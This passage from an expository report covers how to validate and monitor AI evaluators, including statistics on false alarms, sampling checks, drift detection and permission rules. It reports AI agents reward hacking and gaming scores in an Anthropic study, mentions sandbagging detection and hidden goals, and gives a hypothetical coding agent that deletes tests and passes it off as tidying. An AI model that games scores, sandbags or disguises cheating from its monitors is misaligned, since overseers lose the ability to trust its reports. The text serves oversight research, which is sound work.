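In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 1% contained a real problem. Sandbagging may be much rarer. For example, it might appear in 100 of a company's 100,000 transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No sandbagging | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flags are correct, or about 1 in 63. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 850 hours to read them all, and she would still miss the 20 real cases that were not flagged. After 60 false alarms in a row, she might also dismiss a real case.

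For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the evaluator could raise at most 80 false alarms, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%. METR's 1,014 confirmed harmless transcripts couldn't establish a rate that low, because an evaluator with that rate would be expected to flag fewer than one of them. The company would need many thousands of reviewed harmless cases. If it lowered the false-alarm rate only by making the evaluator flag less readily, it would also have to accept more misses.

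Estimating how common sandbagging is from the number of flags is also unreliable here. Assuming a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% gives the correct estimate of 0.1%, but assuming 4.9% gives 0.23%, and assuming 5.1% gives a negative estimate. A company is unlikely to know its false-alarm rate that precisely.

### What the results could justify

The same method works well for common behaviour. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of transcripts, and the evaluator flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, for a total of 14%. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would change only from 10% to 9.9%. A company could therefore allow an evaluator to estimate how often its coding agent cheats, provided the company had checked the evaluator's error rates on its own transcripts and the estimate was well above the uncertainty in those rates.

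The results also support using an evaluator to choose what a person reads first. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time but penalizes nobody. The evaluator still has to rank transcripts usefully, and METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, which leaves the reviewer with many transcripts that look equally suspicious. A credential for this use should include the number of real cases among the first 50 or 100 transcripts in the evaluator's ranking.

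It makes sense to let investigator agents like those in AuditBench suggest leads, because a person can check a specific claim about a model. When an agent reports finding nothing, that is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the agent finds such goals 22% of the time, as it did on the hardest models. Even if the agent never makes a false accusation, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 8%.

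None of these results justifies letting an evaluator declare a model free of sandbagging. The evaluators miss about a fifth of the staged cases, and nobody has measured how many real ones they miss. An evaluator with a 5% false-alarm rate also should not be allowed to penalise an agent for sandbagging without review, since more than 98% of those penalties in the example would be mistakes. Automatic penalties for reward hacking would be easier to defend where cheating is common, but if the rate of cheating were 10%, about a third of the flags would still be false.

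## How many checked judgments justify reliance

A known-answer test measures how well an evaluator judges prepared cases. Before a company relies on the evaluator's everyday verdicts, someone should also check a sample of them, and the sample size depends on how the company will use the verdicts. If it discards an agent's score because of one verdict, it needs to know how often a single verdict is wrong. Individual mistakes matter less if it only reports the share of transcripts in which the agent cheated, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out and the company can correct for the remaining error.

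### When the checks find no errors

Suppose the engineer checks n randomly chosen verdicts and all of them are right. If the evaluator's true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 checks that find no errors support the claim that the evaluator is wrong at most 1% of the time. The engineer can also apply the rule to part of the work, such as the verdicts above a confidence threshold, but then the limit holds only for that part.

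If she finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.75/n, and she needs about 475 checks to support the same 1% limit. With two errors, she needs about 630. She should choose the number of checks in advance, because repeated attempts give a bad evaluator more chances to pass.

A good evaluator can easily fail a test that requires 300 checks without an error. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing. An evaluator that passes may still make many mistakes, since a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 wrong verdicts in 100,000.

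Lijo uses the rule to work out when a company could stop reviewing an AI's drafts. With the example costs in *Counting the Bandages*, review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%, and it takes 352 drafts without an error to show that an AI's rate is that low. In the experiment with financial briefs, the break-even error rate was 4.5%, so about 67 would have been enough. The smaller Claude model wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% and suggests that nobody needed to review them.

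But those 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo admits that counting them as separate checks is generous. If briefs from the same set were always right or wrong together, they would amount to 20 checks, and the upper limit would be about 14%.

The error limit that a clean run supports also depends on how reliably the checker spots wrong verdicts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, applies the rule of three to trials that found no side effects, and recommends asking how thoroughly the trials looked for them. If the engineer recognises only 80% of the wrong verdicts she reads, 300 clean checks support a limit of 1.25% (3/240) rather than 1%. If she recognises only 45.5%, as the very experienced radiologists did, the limit is 2.2%.

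### Why clean checks say little about misses

If 1% of transcripts contain cheating, a random sample of 300 will include about three that do. Catching all three is weak evidence that an evaluator is reliable, because one that misses a third of all cheating would still catch all three about 30% of the time. If only 0.1% of transcripts contain cheating, an evaluator that never flags anything has a 74% chance of making no errors on 300 transcripts.

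The rule of three works for misses if the engineer counts only real problems. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, she needs about 60 of them (3/0.05), and the evaluator has to catch every one. At 1% prevalence, she would have to read about 6,000 random transcripts to find 60, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

This is why companies test for misses on staged or specially collected cases. The specimen credential's 9% miss rate was measured on 200 transcripts with cheating, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%.

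### Sampling what the machine discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit must hand over every document that the other side's request covers. Software may sort a million documents, and usually nobody reads the ones it discards. In an elusion test, a person reads a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that the software should have kept.

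A low elusion rate can hide a high miss rate, because the two are shares of different things. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. The software keeps 100,000 documents and discards 900,000. If 5% of the discarded documents are relevant, it has missed 45,000 of the 100,000, so its miss rate is 45%. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.)

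The second example shows how imprecise the test can be. About 10,000 of 500,000 documents (2%) are relevant. The software discards 491,500 documents, and a reviewer finds 10 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 of those. This suggests that the software missed about a third of the relevant documents, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 17% to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as known when it is also an estimate from a sample.

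In 2023 an American court considered an elusion test that Deal Genius had run in a dispute with O2COOL. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents that its searches had excluded and found two that it should have handed over. The resulting elusion rate of 0.08% doesn't by itself show whether the searches worked. Grossman and Cormack (2020) point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that if only 1% of documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion rate of 1%.

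Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend sampling every stage of the review. Their sample has 400 documents that the reviewers selected, 400 that the reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded before anyone read them. An expert judges all 2,400 in mixed order without knowing which group each came from. The 400 rejected documents, which are easy to overlook, reveal mistakes by the human reviewers. If software finds 70% of the relevant documents and people recognise 70% of those, the whole process finds only 49%.

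If a sample of 1,600 discarded documents contains nothing relevant, Grossman and Cormack put the upper limit on elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, at 0.23%. Their figure is higher than the 0.19% given by the rule of three, apparently because they use a stricter two-sided interval. At 0.23%, a set of 491,500 discarded documents would contain about 1,100 relevant ones.

In the coding case, the equivalent groups are the flags the engineer upholds, the flags she dismisses and the transcripts the evaluator clears. Under the specimen credential, she reads 50 random cleared transcripts a week, or 1,300 over the six months the credential is valid. At the tested error rates, she would find cheating in about six of them. Combining these with the cheating she confirmed among the flags, she would estimate the evaluator's miss rate at between about 3% and 17%. These checks could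 reveal a very bad evaluator, but they couldn't show whether the 9% miss rate in the credential was right.

### Correcting a total for known error rates

A company that knows an evaluator's error rates can work back from its flags to the true rate, as in the first example of 1,000 transcripts. The formula follows from the two sources of flags, real problems and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

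Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Suppose the evaluator flags 9% of transcripts, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. The true rate of cheating is then (0.09 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or about 5.3%. In 1,000 transcripts, about 53 contain cheating, and the evaluator flags 43 of them. It also flags 47 of the 947 transcripts without cheating.

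If the company measured those error rates on 200 transcripts with cheating and 800 without, and the evaluator then judged 10,000 new ones, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from about 3.2% to 7.4%. More than 80% of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so judging a million transcripts instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval. Labeling more transcripts without cheating would help more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval for the corrected rate and a method for deciding how many cases of each kind to label.

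*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. An AI judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Whenever the judge called fewer than 3.2% of the pairs similar, they set the corrected estimate to zero. Such a zero means only that the judge's matches could all have been false alarms. The 3.2% is uncertain because it comes from only three mistakes, so the researchers varied both error rates when they calculated their intervals.

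The correction also becomes unstable when the evaluator is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this to the formula's denominator. If an evaluator misses 60% of problems and has a false-alarm rate of 30%, the denominator is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the corrected estimate by ten percentage points.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI judge of customer-transaction agents recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true defect rate might be between 29% and 56%. This range is a rough illustration, because the paper reports the judge's catch rate over kinds of defect, while the formula needs the rate over individual cases.

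In one batch the same judge flagged nothing. The paper concludes that such a result can't set an upper limit on the true defect rate without independent human data, because the judge might be unable to detect the defects in that batch. If human checks had shown that the judge catches at least a fifth of defects, no flags in 1,000 cases would imply a true rate of at most about 1.5%.

### Human judgments on a random part

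A company doesn't have to know the evaluator's error rates in advance. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which the AI judges every case and people judge a random part. If every case has the same chance of selection, the estimate is

AI average on all cases + average of (human judgment − AI judgment) on the checked cases

Suppose an AI gives 2,000 program repairs an average quality score of 72 out of 100. An engineer scores a random sample of 65, and her scores average 4 points lower than the AI's for the same repairs. Her company would then estimate an average of 68 for all 2,000.

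How much this improves on her scores alone depends on R², the share of the variation in human scores that the AI's scores can predict. Kim's formula for equal selection chances simplifies to

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

where N is the number of AI judgments, n is the number of human ones, and n* is the number of human judgments that would be equally precise by themselves. With an R² of 0.7, 65 human scores and 2,000 AI scores are worth about 200 human scores. If human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would be 68 ± 2.8. The 65 human scores alone would give ± 4.9.

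More AI judgments can't replace people entirely. With an R² of 0.7, the company needs at least 60 human scores to match the precision of 200, however many AI judgments it adds. It also has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the true value were only 0.4, the same 65 human scores would give the precision of about 106 instead of 200.

Kim also considers checking more of the cases where the AI predicts human judgments badly. In one example with two groups of 500 cases, the best plan needs 94 human judgments, checking both groups equally needs about 101, and a poorly divided plan needs 195. Across Kim's comparisons, the best plan saved at most 12.9% over equal checking.

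In the two-stage design, a bad AI evaluator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people choose the checked cases at random and judge them correctly. But for rare problems, adding the AI can make the estimate worse than human checks alone. Suppose the evaluator flags 9% of 10,000 transcripts, and an engineer judges a random sample of 1,000 from the full set. She finds cheating in 53, of which the evaluator flagged 42. The evaluator also flagged 47 of the other 947.

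| Method | Estimated cheating rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's 1,000 judgments alone | 5.3% | 3.9% to 6.7% |
| Correction for error rates | 5.4% | 3.4% to 7.5% |
| Two-stage design, full difference | 5.4% | 3.9% to 6.9% |
| Two-stage design, weighted difference | 5.3% | 4.2% to 6.5% |

The full difference does slightly worse than the engineer alone because she and the evaluator disagree about 58 transcripts, more than the 53 that contain cheating. The last row uses PPI++, a refinement that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes:

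human average + λ × (AI average on all cases − AI average on the checked cases)

The weight λ determines how much the AI's judgments count. A λ of 1 gives the full difference, and a λ of 0 ignores the AI. The best value here is about 0.46, which makes the engineer's 1,000 judgments worth about 1,440.

The correction for error rates gives the widest interval because it estimates both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate from the same 1,000 judgments. The correction makes more sense when the company already has those rates from a large earlier test and can't afford new human judgments.

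### Certifying that a rate is low enough

Sometimes a company doesn't need an estimate, only evidence that a model fails less often than some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, offer a test for this. People label a small random sample, and the company uses it to estimate the AI judge's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. The judge then labels a much larger sample. Since the judge makes mistakes, the company has to convert its limit into a limit on the share of cases flagged:

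α′ = f + (1 − m − f)α

It then lowers α′ to allow for chance:

pass mark = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here N is the number of cases the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good cases in the human sample. The company certifies the model if the judge flags a smaller share of cases than the pass mark. The 1.645 sets the risk of certifying a model that fails too often at about 5%. With fewer human labels, the pass mark falls, which makes the test stricter.

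If the company in the coding case wanted to show that its agent cheats in less than 7% of transcripts, the corresponding limit on flagged transcripts would be 10.2%. Allowing for chance lowers that limit to 8.8%, so the agent would fail, because the evaluator flagged 9%. The agent would pass on the engineer's labels alone, because she found cheating in 5.3% of her sample and the limit with 1,000 labels is about 5.7%.

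Feng, Shen and colleagues prove when this happens. With large samples, adding the judge makes it easier to certify a good model only if

(1 − m − f)² > [α²m(1 − m)/r + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)]

where r is the model's true failure rate. In the coding case, the left side is about 0.55 and the right side about 1.16, so the judge makes the test worse. If the agent cheated in 20% of transcripts and the limit were 25%, the right side would be about 0.53, and the same judge would help slightly. A company that wants to certify that a serious problem is rare may therefore do better with its human labels alone.

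In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the test limited wrongful certifications and did better than human labels alone when the AI judge was good. Methods from the same family as PPI++ usually certified more of the deserving models than the test did. Feng, Shen and colleagues accept this drawback because their test shows how often the judge misses problems and raises false alarms, which helps a company choose a judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the underlying correction is the same as Rogan and Gladen's.

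The test assumes that both samples are random draws from the same population, that the human labels are right, and that the judge does better than chance. Feng, Shen and colleagues describe the 5% risk as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare, as they often are in safety work.

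### What makes the numbers wrong

All these methods depend on random selection. If the engineer skips the longest 20% of transcripts because they take too long to read, she could find 300 correct verdicts in a row even though the evaluator gets a tenth of the long ones wrong. Its overall error rate would then be at least 2%, twice the 1% limit she would get from the rule of three. Kim notes that researchers often compare AI judges with experts on a convenience sample, which can fail in the same way.

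Cases can also stop being a fair test once someone has used them to choose or adjust the judge. If a company tries ten prompts on the same labelled transcripts and keeps the best, that prompt's error rate on those transcripts will look too low. Feng, Shen and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data, and Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a validation sample that nobody used to train or adjust the system.

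Checking more judgments doesn't fix unreliable human labels. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which people reviewing legal documents missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant ones. If the engineer recognised only half of the cheating, the true rate would be about 10.6%, not the 5.3% she estimated. The weighted two-stage interval of 4.2% to 6.5% would exclude the true rate because it is calculated as if her judgments were correct.

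Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge blind first, then revisit the cases where they disagree with the AI and log every changed answer. This could catch cheating that only the evaluator flagged, but the company should keep the engineer's original judgments in case the evaluator's verdict sways her. Feng, Shen and colleagues consider subjective tasks such as safety judgments an unsolved problem for their test, because people disagree about the right label.

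The cases being evaluated can also change. A company can use old error rates to correct estimates for a new model only if the evaluator makes mistakes equally often on both models. Suppose a new version of the coding agent cheats as often as before, in 5.3% of transcripts, but writes in a style that raises the evaluator's false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. The evaluator would flag about 10.9% of its transcripts, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give an estimate of 7.9%. The company would wrongly conclude that cheating had risen by half. A fresh random sample of human judgments on the new version would expose the mistake, even though 300 clean checks of the previous version would not.

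## Checking reliability after permission is granted

The error rates in a credential describe the evaluator on the day of the test. Drift is a later change in those rates, such as a rise in false alarms when a new version of the coding agent writes in a different style. Drift has four main causes, and no single check detects all of them.

### Four causes of drift

The evaluator itself may change. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty AI models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided on them. On 183 random submissions, the share of papers given an accepting score was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. Two Gemini models differed by 53 points on 60 submissions. On another 57 papers, switching to the newer Opus turned 25 acceptances into rejections and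 no rejections into acceptances. The two versions still ranked those papers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.73), so someone using the model to pick the ten best might have noticed little change, while someone applying a fixed pass mark would have accepted far fewer papers.

A new version of an AI marker can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five version changes in AI essay markers on 977 Brazilian practice essays, marked out of 1,000. All five changed the average mark, with shifts ranging from a fall of 133 marks to a rise of 125. Averages don't show how an update changes which work is selected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a new version of the Mistral-Small model was more lenient on average, but the larger effect was that it changed 59% of the research proposals selected as the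 top 30%.

Changes to an evaluator's instructions or tools can matter as much. When Guo replaced the standard system prompt with a single line, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate fell from 82% to 57%, but none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed. An edit that is harmless for one version may not be for another. The investigator in AuditBench succeeded in 22% to 58% of runs, depending on which tools it had.

The cases can also change while the evaluator stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) attributes such drift to changes in user behaviour, an application's policies or the mix of cases. Sunkavalli's results suggest how large the effect could be. One AI marker was harsher than trained human markers by about 1% of the mark range on one set of English-language essays and by 32% on another. Each set had its own marking guide, so the essays may not explain the whole difference.

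Evaluated systems may get better at satisfying the evaluator without getting better at the task. This can happen when a developer trains a model on the evaluator's scores, or tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) measured this last problem in an experiment. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

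The score combined three to five public benchmarks, some of which used AI judges. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This made it harder to score well by exploiting one benchmark. But each reported method was the best of roughly 150, so its score was probably partly luck. With that many attempts, the agents could also have found weaknesses in a judge.

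The researchers checked in several ways for gains that existed only in the score. For each behaviour, they hid one benchmark from the agents and used the operating system to block access to its data. They also ran Petri, Anthropic's auditing agent, on the trained models, tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities. The top-scoring methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Models trained with the methods chosen for further testing also did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri audit, so the improvements weren't confined to the benchmarks the agents had worked on.

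If the score had used only one benchmark, the gains might not have carried over to others. When Chen and colleagues used a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't worked on, it closed 2.0% of the gap on the first and widened it by 11.9% on the second.

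Another check caught models that seemed safer because they refused more requests. In a week-long run on ten behaviours at once, the highest-scoring version of a larger model got 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 21.6.

Even among methods that passed, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. On Petri's scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore seems to have brought no improvement that Petri could detect. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two behaviours, so it remains unclear whether progress had really stopped.

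The auditor, the judge and the agents in these Petri audits were all Claude models, so they could all have had the same blind spots. Petri also stops being an independent test when it supplies the score an agent is trying to improve. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to improve the Petri results of an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, but those figures don't measure how much of the improvement would appear in a different test.

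The study also relied on AI monitors to stop cheating. One read each method's code before training, and others searched the agents' records afterwards. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

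An earlier experiment shows that results may not carry over to a new setting. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Their best method recovered 97% of the possible improvement on chat tasks, 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. Some agents also gamed the score. One ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries.

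The company in the coding case could have the same problem if its developers keep whichever version of the coding agent the evaluator rates highest. The company needs at least one test that the developers don't use to choose between versions.

### Hidden known-answer cases

Exam boards hide scripts with known marks in a human marker's ordinary work. Sunkavalli used a similar check for AI markers, having them re-mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. It caught one model becoming unavailable, which would have been obvious without the check. In a more demanding test, having both versions of a marker score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 marks, took about 100 essays, so a company should decide what size of change matters before choosing how many cases to plant.

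An AI evaluator should receive the planted transcripts through the same queue and in the same format as real ones, with the correct answers stored where it can't read them. The company should keep the transcripts unpublished and replace some regularly, because models may remember public cases. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 previously decided papers it claimed to recognise, when about five would have been expected.

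Known-answer cases can also show where a change came from. If the evaluator flags more cheating, the coding agent may be cheating more or the evaluator may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the evaluator re-score a fixed set of human-labelled cases at regular intervals during live work. A change in the coding agent can't affect those cases, so a shift in their scores must come from the evaluator. In Li's tests, this method identified a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. It also correctly identified a stricter prompt as the cause in 110 of 120 runs where the prompt had distorted the ordinary results.

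If the coding agent invents a new way to cheat, the evaluator may miss it every time and still get every fixed case right.

### Blind checks, outcomes and retests

People have to keep judging current cases to find new kinds of mistakes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an AI judge that screens short explanations of why a service recommends something. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, including some the judge rejected, with extra weight on newer items. During a large trial, the judge's agreement with people stayed within the acceptable range every week. But the reviewers repeatedly found problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures, and some of these required changes to the marking criteria.

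That acceptable range widens when the human raters disagree more with one another. This is fair to the judge when cases are hard, but it could also hide a real decline on those cases. The company in the coding case should therefore keep the engineer's written reasons as well as her agreement rate.

Later outcomes provide another check, though usually a slow one. Guo registered tests of the AI reviewers against ICLR's decisions, due on 16 December 2026. Since the decisions didn't exist when the models reviewed the papers, no model could have memorised them.

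The retest after each version change can be short. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls to the new judge on prepared cases. If the average score has moved, the company may be able to correct it. In Sunkavalli's study, 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove, on average, almost all of a 133-mark fall caused by a version change. Correcting the average doesn't repair individual judgments, though. Even after a similar correction, one AI marker put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. *PromptOps* warns that a new prompt can fix known mistakes but cause errors on cases the judge used to get right, so the retest should include such cases.

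### A control chart for weekly checks

Suppose the engineer now makes 100 blind checks a week and normally disagrees with the evaluator on 5% of them. A control chart plots the number of disagreements each week, and somebody investigates if the number reaches a set limit. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2, and three standard deviations above the usual 5 is about 11.5, so the company sets the limit at 12. If nothing has changed, this produces a false alarm in about 0.4% of weeks, or about once every four and a half years.

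Keeping false alarms this rare also makes detection slow. If the disagreement rate rises to 8%, the engineer will find 12 or more disagreements in only about 10% of weeks, so the alarm will take nearly ten weeks on average. At 1,000 transcripts a week, the evaluator will have judged almost 10,000 by then.

A cumulative test is faster because it remembers earlier weeks. One version, called a CUSUM, keeps a running total:

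new total = previous total + this week's disagreements − 6

If the answer is negative, the total becomes zero. The 6 lies between the 5 disagreements expected normally and the 8 expected after the rise, so the total tends to stay near zero in normal times and to climb by about 2 a week afterwards. The alarm goes off when it reaches 10. Here is an invented example that starts from zero:

| Week | Disagreements | Running total |
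|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 (alarm) |

No single week reached 12 disagreements, so the first chart would not have raised an alarm. If the true disagreement rate is 8%, the cumulative test takes between five and six weeks on average to detect it. The test raises a false alarm about once in five years. The weekly limit is still useful for catching sudden failures, and would probably detect a jump to 15% in the first week.

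Each time the company runs an ordinary significance test after a new check, it adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li tested this way on streams in which nothing had changed, using a conventional 5% threshold, 75% of them produced false alarms. Li's own method works like a series of fair bets that the evaluator has changed. If it hasn't, the bettor's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the company can review the results after every check and treat that growth as an alarm.

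A chart of all disagreements is poor at detecting a rise in misses. If 5% of transcripts contain cheating and the evaluator's miss rate rises from 9% to 30%, the disagreement rate goes up by only about one percentage point. The company could therefore plant 20 known examples of cheating each week and separately chart how many the evaluator misses. An alarm set to go off at 6 or more misses would do so in fewer than 1% of weeks at the 9% miss rate and in about 58% of weeks at the 30% rate.

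### Widening, narrowing and withdrawing permission

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an AI agent should earn autonomy separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that a person checks in full, then proposes actions for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

An agent's promotion depends mainly on its correction rate, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. This rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three periods earlier. If the company has a validated quality test, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or the cases look too unfamiliar. To regain its position, it must qualify again and receive new authorisation.

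This asymmetry makes sense for evaluators. A false alarm gives the engineer some extra reading until somebody investigates, whereas a mistaken promotion can let errors through for months. The promotion rule is flawed because it requires the correction rate to fall, so an evaluator that needed no corrections in either period couldn't be promoted. A better rule would accept a rate that stays low over enough checks.

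A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend occasionally planting checks on the reviewer. They tried parts of their system on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with an AI judge scoring the answers. The average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topics changed and recovered when the system changed its method. They didn't test whether promotions and demotions were correct, and nobody has tested the proposal in ordinary use.

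*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) drops fixed ranks. A person sets the most an agent may ever do, and software works out how much of that the current evidence supports. Evidence can stop counting because it has expired or no longer applies to the situation. In one example, a trading agent's order is waiting in a queue under authorisation number 41 when market conditions change. The agent's limit shrinks, the authorisation number becomes 42, and the system rejects the order because its number is out of date.

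Similarly, in the coding case, the evaluator's permission to clear transcripts would lapse as soon as version 6 of the coding agent arrived. The evaluator itself wouldn't have changed, but its test results came from version 5. Under Shajari's proposal, authority can also return when the evidence recovers, without new human consent unless the policy requires it. That would be risky for an evaluator whose evidence comes partly from other AI judges. Shajari tested the software in prepared scenarios with a simulated broker, so this proposal hasn't been tested in use either.

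A company could borrow from both. These rules for the coding case are an illustration:

| Event | Effect on the permission |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes the model, prompt, tools or threshold | Suspended until the evaluator passes the known-answer test again |
| A new version of the coding agent arrives | The evaluator may rank transcripts, but its clearances don't count until it passes a test on the new version |
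| Either control chart raises an alarm | The same restriction, immediately and without a meeting |
| The evaluator passes a test on a new kind of case | The responsible person may add that kind, with full review at first |
| Nobody can explain or fix a failure | The company withdraws the permission |

Passing the old cases shouldn't widen the permission to new kinds of case, however long the evaluator has done so.

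### After a failure

Suppose the cumulative alarm in week 5 was genuine, and the engineer finds that the coding agent has begun to describe deleted tests as routine tidying and that the evaluator accepts this description. Suspending the evaluator protects next week's results but does nothing about the verdicts people have already used.

First, she has to estimate when the problem began. Week 1 is a reasonable estimate, because the running total was last at zero just before it. The problem may have started sooner, so she should also sample earlier weeks until she reaches a period with the normal error rate. If each verdict carried an authorisation number like Shajari's, she could quickly find every verdict the evaluator gave under the same conditions.

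In five weeks at 1,000 transcripts a week, the evaluator might have cleared about 4,600. Reading them all would take her more than 750 hours at ten minutes each. She can start by searching for transcripts in which the coding agent deleted a test. If a repaired evaluator passes a test that includes the new form of cheating, it could reread the rest and send her every case where its verdict differs from the old evaluator's. She should then read a random sample of the cases where the two evaluators agree, because both may have missed the same thing.

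One confirmed error is reason enough to look for others like it. The search has to include judgments that nobody complained about, because most of the students whom the university course's AI wrongly marked down never appealed.

The company also needs to tell the people who relied on the verdicts, which it can do only if it recorded who used them. The notice should identify the affected verdicts and dates, explain the mistake, and distinguish the results that have changed from those still under review. A team that chose this version of the coding agent because of its score may want to reconsider. If the company published the score, it should publish the correction too. It also needs to correct any affected verdicts that ended up in training data or in the labels used to test another evaluator.

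The original verdicts should stay on file, marked as withdrawn, so that an outsider can later see what people knew when they acted. The missed transcripts can be added to the known-answer cases. Before the evaluator returns to work, it has to pass the enlarged test, and the responsible person has to sign a new permission.

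## The argument for relying on AI evaluators without case-by-case review

Even with all these checks, nobody reads most of the evaluator's verdicts. Under the specimen credential, it clears about 926 of 1,000 transcripts a week and the engineer reads 50 of those, so the company relies on about 876 verdicts that no person has checked. A full argument for this kind of deference has five premises:

1. People can't review every judgment.
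2. The evaluator's measured error rate is low enough.
3. The cases in the test resemble the cases the evaluator will meet.
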